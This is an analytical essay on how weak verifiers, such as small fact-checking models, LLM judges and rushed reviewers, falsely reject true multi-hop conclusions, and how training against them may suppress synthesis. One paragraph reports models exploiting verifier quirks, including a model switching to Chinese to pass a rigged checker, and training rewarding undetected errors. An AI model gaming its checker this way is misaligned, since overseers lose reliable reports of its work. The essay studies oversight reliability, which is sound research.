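# Does fitting outputs to weak verifiers push models toward saying only what is easy to check?

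## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model can write an answer faster than a person can check it, and in some fields it can write answers that few people can check. Developers therefore give much of the checking to something cheaper or less capable than the model, such as a short program, a small classifier, a second language model, or a person with only a few minutes. They also shape the model's output so that the checker can handle it. For example, they may require the model to split its text into single facts, cite a source for each fact, keep to a fixed format, or set out its reasoning in short steps.

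Such shaping makes many mistakes easier to catch. But some sound conclusions are hard to check because they rest on several sources or a chain of inferences. If a checker rejects these more often than it rejects plain facts, a model shaped to satisfy it may stop writing such conclusions.

### Why the checker is weaker than the author

A weak verifier is a person, model or program that checks outputs it could not have produced itself, or that has little time or ability to check them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that an ideal verifier, which gives the right verdict on every answer, is often too expensive to run or impossible to build, so developers use a cheaper, weaker one.

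The most obvious reason to use a weak verifier is to save money. A developer can ask a strong language model to check every sentence of an answer, but many methods for doing this call the model repeatedly or have it write out a long chain of reasoning for each claim. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) judge this too expensive for real applications and instead train a classifier with under a billion parameters. Their classifier outscored the far larger GPT-4o on a benchmark of fact-checking tasks, so a verifier that could not have written an answer may still be able to check it well.

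Speed matters most during training, because the run has to wait while the verifier judges new answers. VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence on each, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut that to under five seconds in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, mostly by running the steps in parallel. This made VeriScore fast enough to use as a training signal.

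Human reviewers also run short of time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before models produce work that experts cannot understand. Even an expert engineer is a weak verifier if she has forty changes to approve in a morning.

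A verifier can also be weak because it is less capable than the model it checks. Scalable oversight is the research field concerned with supervising AI systems whose capabilities may exceed those of a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) puts it. This gap already appears when one model checks another. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves in obvious ways, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in public use,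 the overseer is often the user, who must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

### Checkability and its two errors

Checkability is how reliably a given verifier can accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives a stricter, formal definition. It calls a model that writes solutions checkable if its solutions are always correct and convincing to the verifier, and if no deceptive model from the same family can get a wrong solution past that verifier. Legibility is checkability for human readers, and researchers usually measure it by how accurately and quickly people judge an output. A program can reliably check some solutions that people find hard to follow.

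How easy a text is to check depends on the verifier. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two verifiers over the same 2,000 claims. A small fact-checking model marked 28.8% of them as unsupported, and a language model acting as judge marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% failed both checks. Without a trusted answer for each claim, nobody can tell which verifier was wrong when the two disagreed.

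A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a claim that is true and supported, and a false acceptance when it accepts a claim that is false or unsupported. For example, a program that compares strings of characters may reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5" (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). *Checking the Checkers*, the survey of 58 studies of verifier errors that gives this example, also reports a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances, while a language model checking the same kind of answer had a false-rejection rate of 16.2% and a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%.

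### An invented example

The following case is invented. An engineer asks a model what happened to a pump and supplies three documents.

- Source 1: the last service took place in March 2019.
- Source 2: service is due every 24 months.
- Source 3: the pump failed in July 2022.

The claim that service was 16 months overdue when the pump failed does not appear in any of the three sources. To reach it, a reader has to add 24 months to March 2019, which gives March 2021, and then count the months to July 2022, assuming source 1 is current up to the failure. This is a multi-hop claim, which a verifier can confirm only by connecting two or more separate facts. Each connected fact is one hop, so this claim has three. A verifier that checks the claim against one source at a time will not find enough support in any of them.

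An experienced engineer would probably go further and write that neglect probably contributed to the failure. Nobody can deduce that from the three documents, because pumps fail for many reasons and the judgement draws on general knowledge of what happens to machinery without maintenance. It may still be the most useful sentence in the answer. Synthesis means drawing a conclusion from several sources or observations when none of them states it, and the term covers both the overdue claim and the neglect judgement.

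A more capable verifier would accept the overdue claim but still reject the neglect judgement. Lei and colleagues call a claim grounded in a document if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. If we treat the three sources as one document, the overdue claim is grounded, so a verifier that rejects it has made a mistake. The neglect judgement is not grounded, so even a flawless verifier would reject it, as its designers intended.

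Claims that connect several facts are common in ordinary model output. Lei and colleagues took supported sentences that six language models had written from documents and used GPT-4o to map the facts behind them. In question answering, 51% of the sentences rested on one fact, 33% on two connected facts and 16% on three or more.

### Where a verifier acts on the output

Developers can apply a check during training, while the model is writing, or after it has finished.

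In training, the verdict becomes a reward. Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error: the model writes several answers to the same question, the verifier scores each, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the strength and direction of the push on answer i is its advantage,

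A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the answers to that question. Suppose the model writes four answers about the pump. Three list the dates, and the verifier accepts them. The fourth adds the overdue claim, and the verifier rejects it. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each list of dates gets a push of +0.58 and the fourth answer a push of −1.73. The fourth answer was correct, but its correctness appears nowhere in the calculation.

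Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the matching point about false acceptance in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, so it rewards a correct answer and an undetected error equally. Models can also adapt to a verifier's quirks. When Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker to reject correct answers written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

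A developer can also impose a rule while the model is writing. The rule can be in the prompt (the instructions that the model receives with the question) or in the decoder (the code that selects each next piece of text and can block any piece that would break a required format). *SAFE* (2026), a method for questions that need several passages, includes such rules in its prompt. An "attribution step" must extract one fact from a single passage and may not combine passages. A "logical step" may perform one comparison, calculation or inference, using earlier steps only. The model can still make the overdue claim under these rules, because it can take one fact from each source, then work out the due date, then count the months. If the prompt allowed only attribution steps, the model could not make the claim without breaking the rule.

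The last opportunity is a filter on the finished text. Cloud providers sell such filters. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one that compares a response with a reference source. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a claim counts as grounded only if one or more of the supplied facts entail all of it, so the filter could pass the overdue claim but not the neglect judgement.

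Research versions often score claims more crudely. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) splits an answer into atomic claims, scores each one, and removes those below a threshold set using labelled examples. For each document, the program multiplies its similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then uses the highest product as the claim's score. Only the best-matching document counts, so a claim that draws a little from each of three documents gets credit for only one. Similarity is also a loose measure, and the overdue claim might still pass because it shares words with source 2. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), stricter thresholds left fewer answers with any claims in them, but the remaining answers were better supported.

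Researchers can count the true claims that a filter removes by comparing the text before and after filtering. When training has stopped a model from writing such claims, there is no unfiltered text to compare, and the only way to find the missing claims is to compare the model with an earlier or differently trained version.

At these points developers impose four main kinds of constraint:

- Atomic claims: each statement must carry a single piece of information, so that a verifier can check it alone.
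- Support from a source: some supplied document must back each statement.
- Fixed format: the answer must fit a template, such as a form with set fields.
- Small checkable steps: the reasoning must advance in moves short enough for the verifier to check one at a time.

### Three costs that need separate evidence

Omission cost means true and useful conclusions that a model stops stating because of the check. In the pump case, the model lists three dates but states no conclusion. Accuracy cost means correct answers lost because the output had to be checkable or take a certain form. For example, the model has to fill in a field before it has worked out the dates, so it enters 14 months when it would otherwise have reached the correct answer of 16. The third cost is a loss of usefulness to the reader. The model gets everything right and leaves nothing out, but it spreads the answer over nine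 clipped sentences, each with its own citation, and the engineer has to work out how they fit together.

An experiment that detects one of these can easily miss the others. A test question such as "By how many months was service overdue?" can reveal a loss of accuracy but not an omission, because it prompts the model for the conclusion it might otherwise have left out. To detect an omission, researchers have to ask what happened to the pump and see whether the model mentions the overdue service unprompted. The "legibility tax" that Kim and Lee (2026) try to reduce in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* is also a loss of accuracy, which can occur without any omission.

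Shorter answers don't always contain fewer true statements. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with a reward for accuracy. A long answer earned the main part of the reward only if every atomic claim in it passed. On FactScore, a test of long factual answers written without reference documents, one version of this training cut the number of claims per answer from 16.6 to 8.0 and raised the share of correct claims from 28.7% to 75.7%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 4.8 correct claims per answer before training and 6.1 after. On Facts Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2 and the correct share rose from 83.6% to 93.1%, so correct claims per answer fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. These figures don't show whether a reader would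 have missed the lost claims or whether any of them were synthesis.

The reward is no better a guide. In the copying experiments in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), it rose while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and fewer of them contained the expected answer. Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of problem by separately rewarding the share of claims that are correct, the number of correct claims and the overall quality of the answer. Their reward therefore reflects several ways an answer can get worse, but the two terms that count claims give a correct multi-hop claim no more credit than a correct date.

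### The claim to test

If the worry is right, the share of correct multi-hop conclusions will fall after shaping by more than their error rate justifies. Some drop is justified because these conclusions are riskier, which gives a cautious overseer reason to let fewer through. If a model gets each of three facts right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86% of the time, before any mistake in combining them.

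A fair comparison therefore sets multi-hop conclusions beside one-hop claims that are equally likely to be wrong, such as obscure dates. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that there are 100 of each and that 80 in each group are correct. If the model still states 40 of the correct multi-hop conclusions and 70 of the correct one-hop claims after the shaping, the error rate cannot explain the difference, and the prediction holds. If it still states 55 of the correct ones in each group, the shaping has made it more reticent in general, which is a drawback, but has not selected against synthesis.

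This test requires open questions, outputs from before and after the shaping, and a label on each claim giving its number of hops and whether it is true. Anyone with a calendar can label the overdue claim, but labelling the neglect judgement would require someone who knows pumps, and perhaps an inspection of the broken one.

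## Which true statements weak verifiers reject

A false-rejection rate covers only claims that are true and supported, so it isn't affected by multi-hop claims being more likely to be wrong. If a verifier rejects 10% of supported one-hop claims and 30% of supported multi-hop claims, the difference is a fault in the verifier, and training would pass that fault on to the model.

Researchers could measure such a difference on multi-hop fact verification. In this task, the verifier receives a claim and one or more documents, and has to connect facts from different places to judge whether the documents support the claim. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the claim is accepted or rejected based on a threshold, often 0.5.

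### What researchers count as a hop

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 26,000 claims that researchers still use to test verifiers. It defined a claim's number of hops as the number of Wikipedia articles the claim rests on. One two-hop claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. To add a hop, annotators replaced Carpentier's name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a reader first has to look up who that was. They could add a fourth hop by replacing another name.

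In 2020 the hardest part was finding the articles. A keyword search that returned 100 articles per claim found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 15% of four-hop claims. When Jiang and colleagues gave a small language model the right evidence, its accuracy varied little with the number of hops, at 79.8% for two, 83.5% for three and 78.6% for four. *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly steady accuracy for a later system, at 79.9%, 78.2% and 78.0%.

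Part of the 2020 accuracy came from clues in the wording of the claims, so these figures may make extra hops seem less harmful than they are when the verifier has the evidence. A model that saw no evidence still classified 57.5% of the two-hop claims, 67.7% of the three-hop claims and 63.6% of the four-hop claims correctly. Seeing the evidence therefore added 22 points at two hops but only about 15 at three and four.

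Accuracy also mixes the two kinds of error, so verifiers with the same accuracy can have very different false-rejection rates. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with a 7-billion-parameter verifier on a dataset of answers to experts' questions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The smaller verifier's rates were nearly the reverse, and the average of the two rates, known as balanced accuracy, was the same for both verifiers.

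### How a small verifier learns to combine facts

The smaller verifier in that comparison belongs to the MiniCheck family. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained the original models (*MiniCheck*, 2024). The best one has 770 million parameters and came close to GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of human-labeled claims, at less than 1/400 of the cost.

Part of the training data teaches the verifier to combine sentences. Tang and colleagues split a claim into single facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each, so that the fact follows only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all the sentences, as an example of a supported claim. For an unsupported one, they left out one sentence of a pair and had GPT-4 write the document again. One claim is that the Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000. The supporting document includes both the stadium's old capacity of 1,500 and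 the renovations that doubled it. The other document gives the old capacity but leaves out the doubling.

The rest of the synthetic data came from real news articles. Without the 14,000 synthetic examples, the model's balanced accuracy on the benchmark fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. But the longest synthetic document has only 493 words, so the model always received both halves of the evidence together during this training.

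### Why checking in chunks loses evidence

Real documents are often longer. In two of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact they average more than 1,600 words, while the 770-million-parameter model takes in about 500 at a time. The program therefore cuts each document into chunks at sentence boundaries, scores the claim against every chunk, and keeps the highest score:

score(document, claim) = max over k of score(chunk k, claim).

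This rule is sensible for a one-hop claim. If one chunk records that the last service was in March 2019, it doesn't matter that the others don't.

The rule can fail for the claim that the pump's service was 16 months overdue. Suppose the engineer's three sources are pages of one long maintenance file. The first chunk contains the date of the last service and the 24-month interval, so a reader can work out that service was due in March 2021, but not when the pump failed. The second chunk contains the report of the failure in July 2022, but nothing about service. The verifier might score the claim 0.35 on the first chunk and 0.20 on the second, and the program would keep the 0.35 and reject the claim. The same verifier might return 0.90 if given both chunks at once.

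Both low scores are correct, since neither chunk supports the claim by itself. The mistake comes from the rule that combines them. A lower threshold wouldn't fix this. At 0.3 the overdue claim would pass, but so might a claim that service was 30 months overdue, because the first chunk has no evidence for one figure over the other.

Tang and colleagues apply the same rule to separate documents, counting a claim as supported only if a single document supports it. They say a developer could join several documents into one input, but they didn't find this necessary for their datasets. They also acknowledge that those datasets don't require reasoning across documents or over widely separated evidence, so a good score on the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier can handle claims like this one.

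Godbole and Jia used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which can process a long document whole, to measure the effect of chunking. They ran it on the same claims twice, once with whole documents and once with chunks of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the longer documents, chunking made it accept claims 6% less often on average. It rejected more supported claims, but also more unsupported ones.

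To find the claims most at risk, they compared the share of each claim's two-word sequences found anywhere in the document with the share found in the best single chunk. A difference means that the claim draws its wording from more than one chunk. Verdicts on such claims switched from acceptance to rejection more than 10% of the time in 8 of 11 datasets, while switches the other way stayed below 5%. When a claim's wording fitted into one chunk, the verdict changed less than 10% of the time in 9 of the 11. Shared word pairs are only a rough sign of how many facts a claim connects, but these results are direct evidence that chunking is worst for claims with scattered support.

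### Conclusions in new words

Wording can be an obstacle as well as chunking. Godbole and Jia found that all five verifiers they tested accepted fewer supported claims when the wording differed from the document's. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers also caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document. This bias tends to work against synthesis because synthesis states something that no source states. For example, none of the three pump documents contains the word "overdue".

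A weak verifier can reject a true claim even when all the evidence is in one sentence. In an example from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and the claim gives it as 100C. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejects the claim. A verifier with only a billion parameters, which Rao and Callison-Burch trained to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, accepts it, although its reasoning equates 100C with 100F before getting the conversion right.

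Whether MiniCheck made a mistake here depends on how much outside knowledge a reader may use. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes a claim as ambiguous if checking it takes outside knowledge that some readers may lack, such as that H₂O is water. The temperature conversion could count as ambiguous by that standard. The overdue claim is a clearer case of a mistake, because checking it takes only the documents and a calendar.

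### Few connected claims in training and testing

Lei and colleagues suspected that small verifiers do badly on multi-hop claims partly because their training data contains too few such claims. To count hops, they had GPT-4o turn each document into a list of facts, each linking two things, such as a pump and a service date. GPT-4o then picked out the facts relevant to a claim, and the number of hops was the size of the largest connected group among those facts. They counted hops only for supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no chain of facts in the document.

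They compared model-written claims from three kinds of task with claims from MiniCheck's training data:

| Hops | Text written from data records | News summaries | Answers to questions | MiniCheck training claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

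The last column covers only the half of MiniCheck's synthetic data that came from news articles. It leaves out the half in which each fact depends on two sentences, so the training data as a whole is probably less lopsided than the column suggests.

The method also counts connections between facts, whether or not the claim draws an inference from them. It would probably count three hops in the sentence "The pump, which is due for service every 24 months and was last serviced in March 2019, failed in July 2022," as in the overdue claim, but this sentence only repeats the sources. The large share of multi-hop claims in ordinary model output therefore doesn't mean that half of that output is synthesis.

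Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 claims from nine datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and sorted the explanations by the kind of reasoning used. In most, GPT-4o-mini just found a passage that matched or contradicted the claim. It combined several pieces of information much less often overall, though it did so in about half the cases in one dataset of news summaries. It checked claims step by step least often. The highest rate was about 0.9%, in RAGTruth, the dataset from which Lei and colleagues took their model-written claims.

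These proportions come from one model's explanations, and another model might have explained the same verdicts differently. Rao and Callison-Burch also kept only the 24,100 explanations whose verdict agreed with the human label. If GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes on claims that need synthesis, this filter removed some of those claims. Still, a verifier can evidently score well on these datasets while doing badly at synthesis.

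### What the errors look like

Rao and Callison-Burch categorized the mistakes of their weak verifier, a billion-parameter model. Two of the categories apply directly to multi-hop claims. "Insufficient aggregation" is failing to combine information from several sentences, and "overcautiousness" is rejecting a claim unless the document states every part of it. In one case of overcautiousness, the model rejected a supported claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes.

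The mix of errors varied by subject. On general claims, the most common error was accepting a claim because its words resembled the document's (5.3% of all claims), followed by insufficient aggregation (4.6%). On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 41.4% of the errors were overcautious. On claims based on school mathematics problems, 43.2% of the errors were failed calculations, 25.0% were overcautious and 22.7% were insufficient aggregation. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a larger verifier might well make different mistakes.

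Lei and colleagues come closest to measuring a false-rejection rate for multi-hop claims. They selected supported claims about Wikipedia topics that need at least two sentences of evidence. They then removed sentences from a copy of each document so that it no longer fully supported the claim. A verifier that connects the evidence should accept the claim with the original document and reject it with the edited copy.

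Lei and colleagues report how often each verifier got both verdicts right, as a share of all claims and as a share of the claims it accepted with the original document. Dividing the first share by the second gives the share of supported claims that the verifier accepted, and the rest are false rejections. The table applies this calculation to MiniCheck and to their own verifier, FactCG, which was trained on MiniCheck's data plus about 16,700 multi-hop examples. They built both verifiers on the same three underlying models.

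| Underlying model | False rejections, MiniCheck | False rejections, FactCG | Accepted claims that still passed with the damaged document, MiniCheck | The same, FactCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 29% | 55% | 66% | 46% |
| DeBERTa | 30% | 24% | 62% | 55% |
| Flan-T5 | 22% | 29% | 63% | 54% |

Every version rejected more than a fifth of these supported claims. There are no matching figures for one-sentence claims, so the table can't show that the verifiers reject multi-hop claims more often. The documents come from a dataset whose documents average over 1,600 words, and all six verifiers process documents in chunks, so chunking may have caused some of the rejections.

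The last two columns show that when MiniCheck accepted a claim, it usually still accepted it after the necessary evidence was removed. It therefore relied little on connecting the facts in many of its correct acceptances, and it could accept an unsupported conclusion that sounds right in the same way. The extra multi-hop examples reduced this problem in all three models, but they lowered false rejections in only one and nearly doubled them in another. Lei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model, which also affects the balance between false acceptances and false rejections.

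### Larger verifiers and better training data

Larger models do much better on complex claims. Seo and colleagues tested 13 verifiers on claims from 14 datasets, including HoVer and CoverBench, which contains difficult claims about tables and other complex formats. Before comparing the verifiers, they corrected labels and set aside ambiguous cases. Their score, macro F1, averages performance on supported and unsupported claims, so it doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances. The first two models in the table received nine worked examples with each task.

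| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 75.1 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 83.7 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), standard training | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck (8 billion), with multi-hop examples | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |

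MiniCheck, a small verifier, trails o1 by 3.4 points on both LLM-AggreFact and SciFact, but by 10.4 on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench. The CoverBench gap may come as much from difficulty reading tables as from difficulty connecting facts, so HoVer is the better guide to performance on multi-hop claims.

The last two rows show how much of this gap training can close. Seo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, adding 25,200 synthetic multi-hop examples the second time to make ClearCheck. A large model wrote these examples by taking a fact from one Wikipedia article, asking a question about it, and answering the question from another article. For example, it took the fact that computers can execute programs and asked what a program is. After several rounds, it wrote a claim that depended on the whole chain of facts. To make unsupported examples, Seo and colleagues removed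 some of the articles or changed a detail in the claim.

The additional examples raised the score on HoVer from 75.6 to 81.0, closing more than half the gap to o1 and almost matching the 405-billion-parameter Llama. On CoverBench, they closed a little under half the gap. Scores on the simpler datasets also rose slightly. The HoVer portion has only about 280 claims, and the training examples resemble it because both link Wikipedia articles in chains. The improvement on CoverBench is more reassuring because CoverBench is less similar to the training examples. ClearCheck scored about the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first, so the benefit seems to come from the examples themselves.

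The people who labeled these datasets also appear to have missed some support that the documents contained. Seo and colleagues began with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. After they corrected 117 labels and removed 159 ambiguous claims, 897 supported and 693 unsupported claims remained. The number of supported claims grew despite the removals, so most of the corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". However, Seo and colleagues used language models to choose which labels to re-examine, so the corrections may not reflect human errors in general.

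Small and large verifiers also disagree outside benchmarks. In the audit of Reddit's AI search tool, MiniCheck marked far more claims as unsupported than the language model acting as judge. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* reports that the two agreed moderately when the evidence was a comment quoted in the answer (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but barely more than chance when the tool had retrieved the evidence without showing it (0.09). This would be consistent with the small verifier missing less obvious support, but the audit has no trusted labels and doesn't count hops.

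None of these studies breaks false rejections down by number of hops, and none tests a frontier model from 2026 on multi-hop claims. The strongest verifier in Seo and colleagues' comparison is the December 2024 version of o1. Its lead over MiniCheck, together with ClearCheck's improvement, suggests that much of the difficulty with multi-hop claims comes from particular small verifiers and their training data. It is less certain how much of the improvement is a drop in false rejections, because FactCG's results are mixed.

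Training cannot fix the loss from chunking, because a verifier cannot use a fact that is missing from its input. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck can process long documents without splitting them, so a developer who can run it can avoid much of this loss. When the evidence is in separate documents, the developer also has to combine them into one input, as Tang and colleagues suggest.

Neither change would get the neglect judgement accepted, because the documents don't establish it. The developer would have to change the standard to allow conclusions that the evidence makes likely but doesn't prove.

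## How uneven rejection changes what a trained model says

Training can turn a modest difference in rejection rates into a much larger difference in what a model writes. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of one-hop claims but only 70% of claims with three or more hops. Filtering outputs with this verifier would remove 30% of the deeper claims. A model trained against it could stop making nearly all of them, because it can learn to avoid that type of claim.

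### The reweighting formula

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that training doesn't ruin its grammar or general competence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the average reward for that answer. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

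At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β = constant.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

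For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If the verifier accepts one kind of claim less often than another, its relative odds after training therefore fall exponentially as the gap between their acceptance rates grows. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an example with the KL coefficient β set to 0.001, which they call a common setting. A reward difference of 0.1 then multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by 2.6 × 10⁴³.

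Real training runs stop long before that extreme, and many have no explicit penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still consider the formula a reasonable model, because training starts from the original model and rarely runs to convergence, so the result usually stays close to the original. On that reading, β roughly represents how hard the developer trains. The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

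### A worked example

For simplicity, each answer in this example contains one claim. The original shares below are the mix of hops that Lei and colleagues found in answers to questions. The acceptance rates are invented.

| | One hop | Two hops | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original share | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Invented acceptance rate | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Share after training, β = 1 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
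| Share after training, β = 0.1 | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The shares in the last row are proportional to 51, 33 and 16 multiplied by exp(9.5), exp(8.5) and exp(7), respectively. Dividing all three products by exp(9.5) gives 51, 12.1 and 1.3, and each share is one of these numbers divided by their sum, about 64.5.

This calculation gives every three-hop claim the same reward of 0.70, whether or not the verifier would accept it. That suits a model that has learned to treat a kind of claim as risky but cannot predict individual verdicts. A model that could predict every verdict would write only claims that pass. Those claims would all earn the same reward, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so three-hop claims would make up about 13% of the total even at a very small β.

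Real training probably falls between 2% and 13% on these numbers, depending on how well the model can predict the verifier. The model's answers could also be less varied than either calculation implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot reproduce the ideal mix of accepted answers, a small β pushes it toward repeating a few of them.

Most answers contain several claims, so the scoring rule matters a great deal. For example, if the reward is 1 when every claim passes and 0 otherwise, an answer with three one-hop claims has an expected reward of 0.95³, or 0.86, assuming independent verdicts. Adding a three-hop claim lowers the expected reward to 0.60, and at β = 0.1 the odds of including that claim fall to about 8% of their earlier value. If the reward is instead the share of claims that pass, adding the claim lowers the expected reward only from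 0.95 to 0.89, and the odds fall to about 54% of their earlier value.

### Filtering and best-of-n

A filter applied after generation removes rejected claims without changing the model. Out of 100 claims in the example, about 48 one-hop, 28 two-hop and 11 three-hop claims would survive, or 55%, 32% and 13% of what remains. Readers lose about five of the sixteen three-hop claims, but a developer can inspect those five and recover the true ones by switching to a better verifier. If the developer had instead trained the model against the verifier, they would have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

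Another option is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and a program shows the user the one with the highest score. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, at least one of four answers almost always passes in this example. Picking at random among the answers that pass gives the same shares as the filter, and a larger n hardly changes them.

Researchers often use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to estimate how far best-of-n moves the output from the original model. The true KL divergence can be very different, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). In the pump-style example above, the formula gives 0.64 for four answers and 3.6 for a hundred, but the true value never exceeds 0.13, because the selection can at most remove the 12% of claims that the verifier rejects.

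Selection by a graded score can remove many more of the deeper claims. If every one-hop claim scored higher than every deeper claim, the user would see a deeper claim only when all four answers contained one. That would happen 6% of the time (0.49⁴), although 49% of the original claims are deeper.

Filtering can greatly improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had models write 64 answers to each problem and used GPT-4o to discard those it judged wrong. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points after both models' answers were filtered.

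### Justified and unjustified selection

Selection against deeper claims is justified only to the extent that the verifier accepts them less often because more of them are wrong, rather than because it rejects a larger share of the true ones.

The same acceptance rates can come from differences in how often claims are true or from verifier errors. Suppose that 95% of one-hop claims and 70% of three-hop claims are true. A verifier that makes no mistakes will accept 95% and 70%. Now suppose that 95% of both kinds are true, and that the verifier's only error is rejecting 26% of the true three-hop claims. It will again accept 95% of one-hop claims and about 70% of three-hop claims. The average rewards are the same in both cases, and the formula predicts the same shares after training.

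A researcher can tell the two apart by using labeled claims from the original model to compare false-rejection rates at different numbers of hops. The acceptance rate among false claims matters too, because false acceptances can offset false rejections in the overall acceptance rate. If 70% of three-hop claims are true and the verifier accepts 80% of the true ones and 47% of the false ones, it accepts about 70% overall, the same as a perfect verifier.

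Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test using problem difficulty instead of hops. They defined difficulty by how often 15 models solved the problem, and measured acceptance of correct and incorrect answers separately. Verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi cite this work's false-rejection rates as 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

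The verifiers tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct work. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. A problem's difficulty is not the same as its number of hops, but this is good evidence that verifiers can unjustifiably select against the answers that are hardest to produce.

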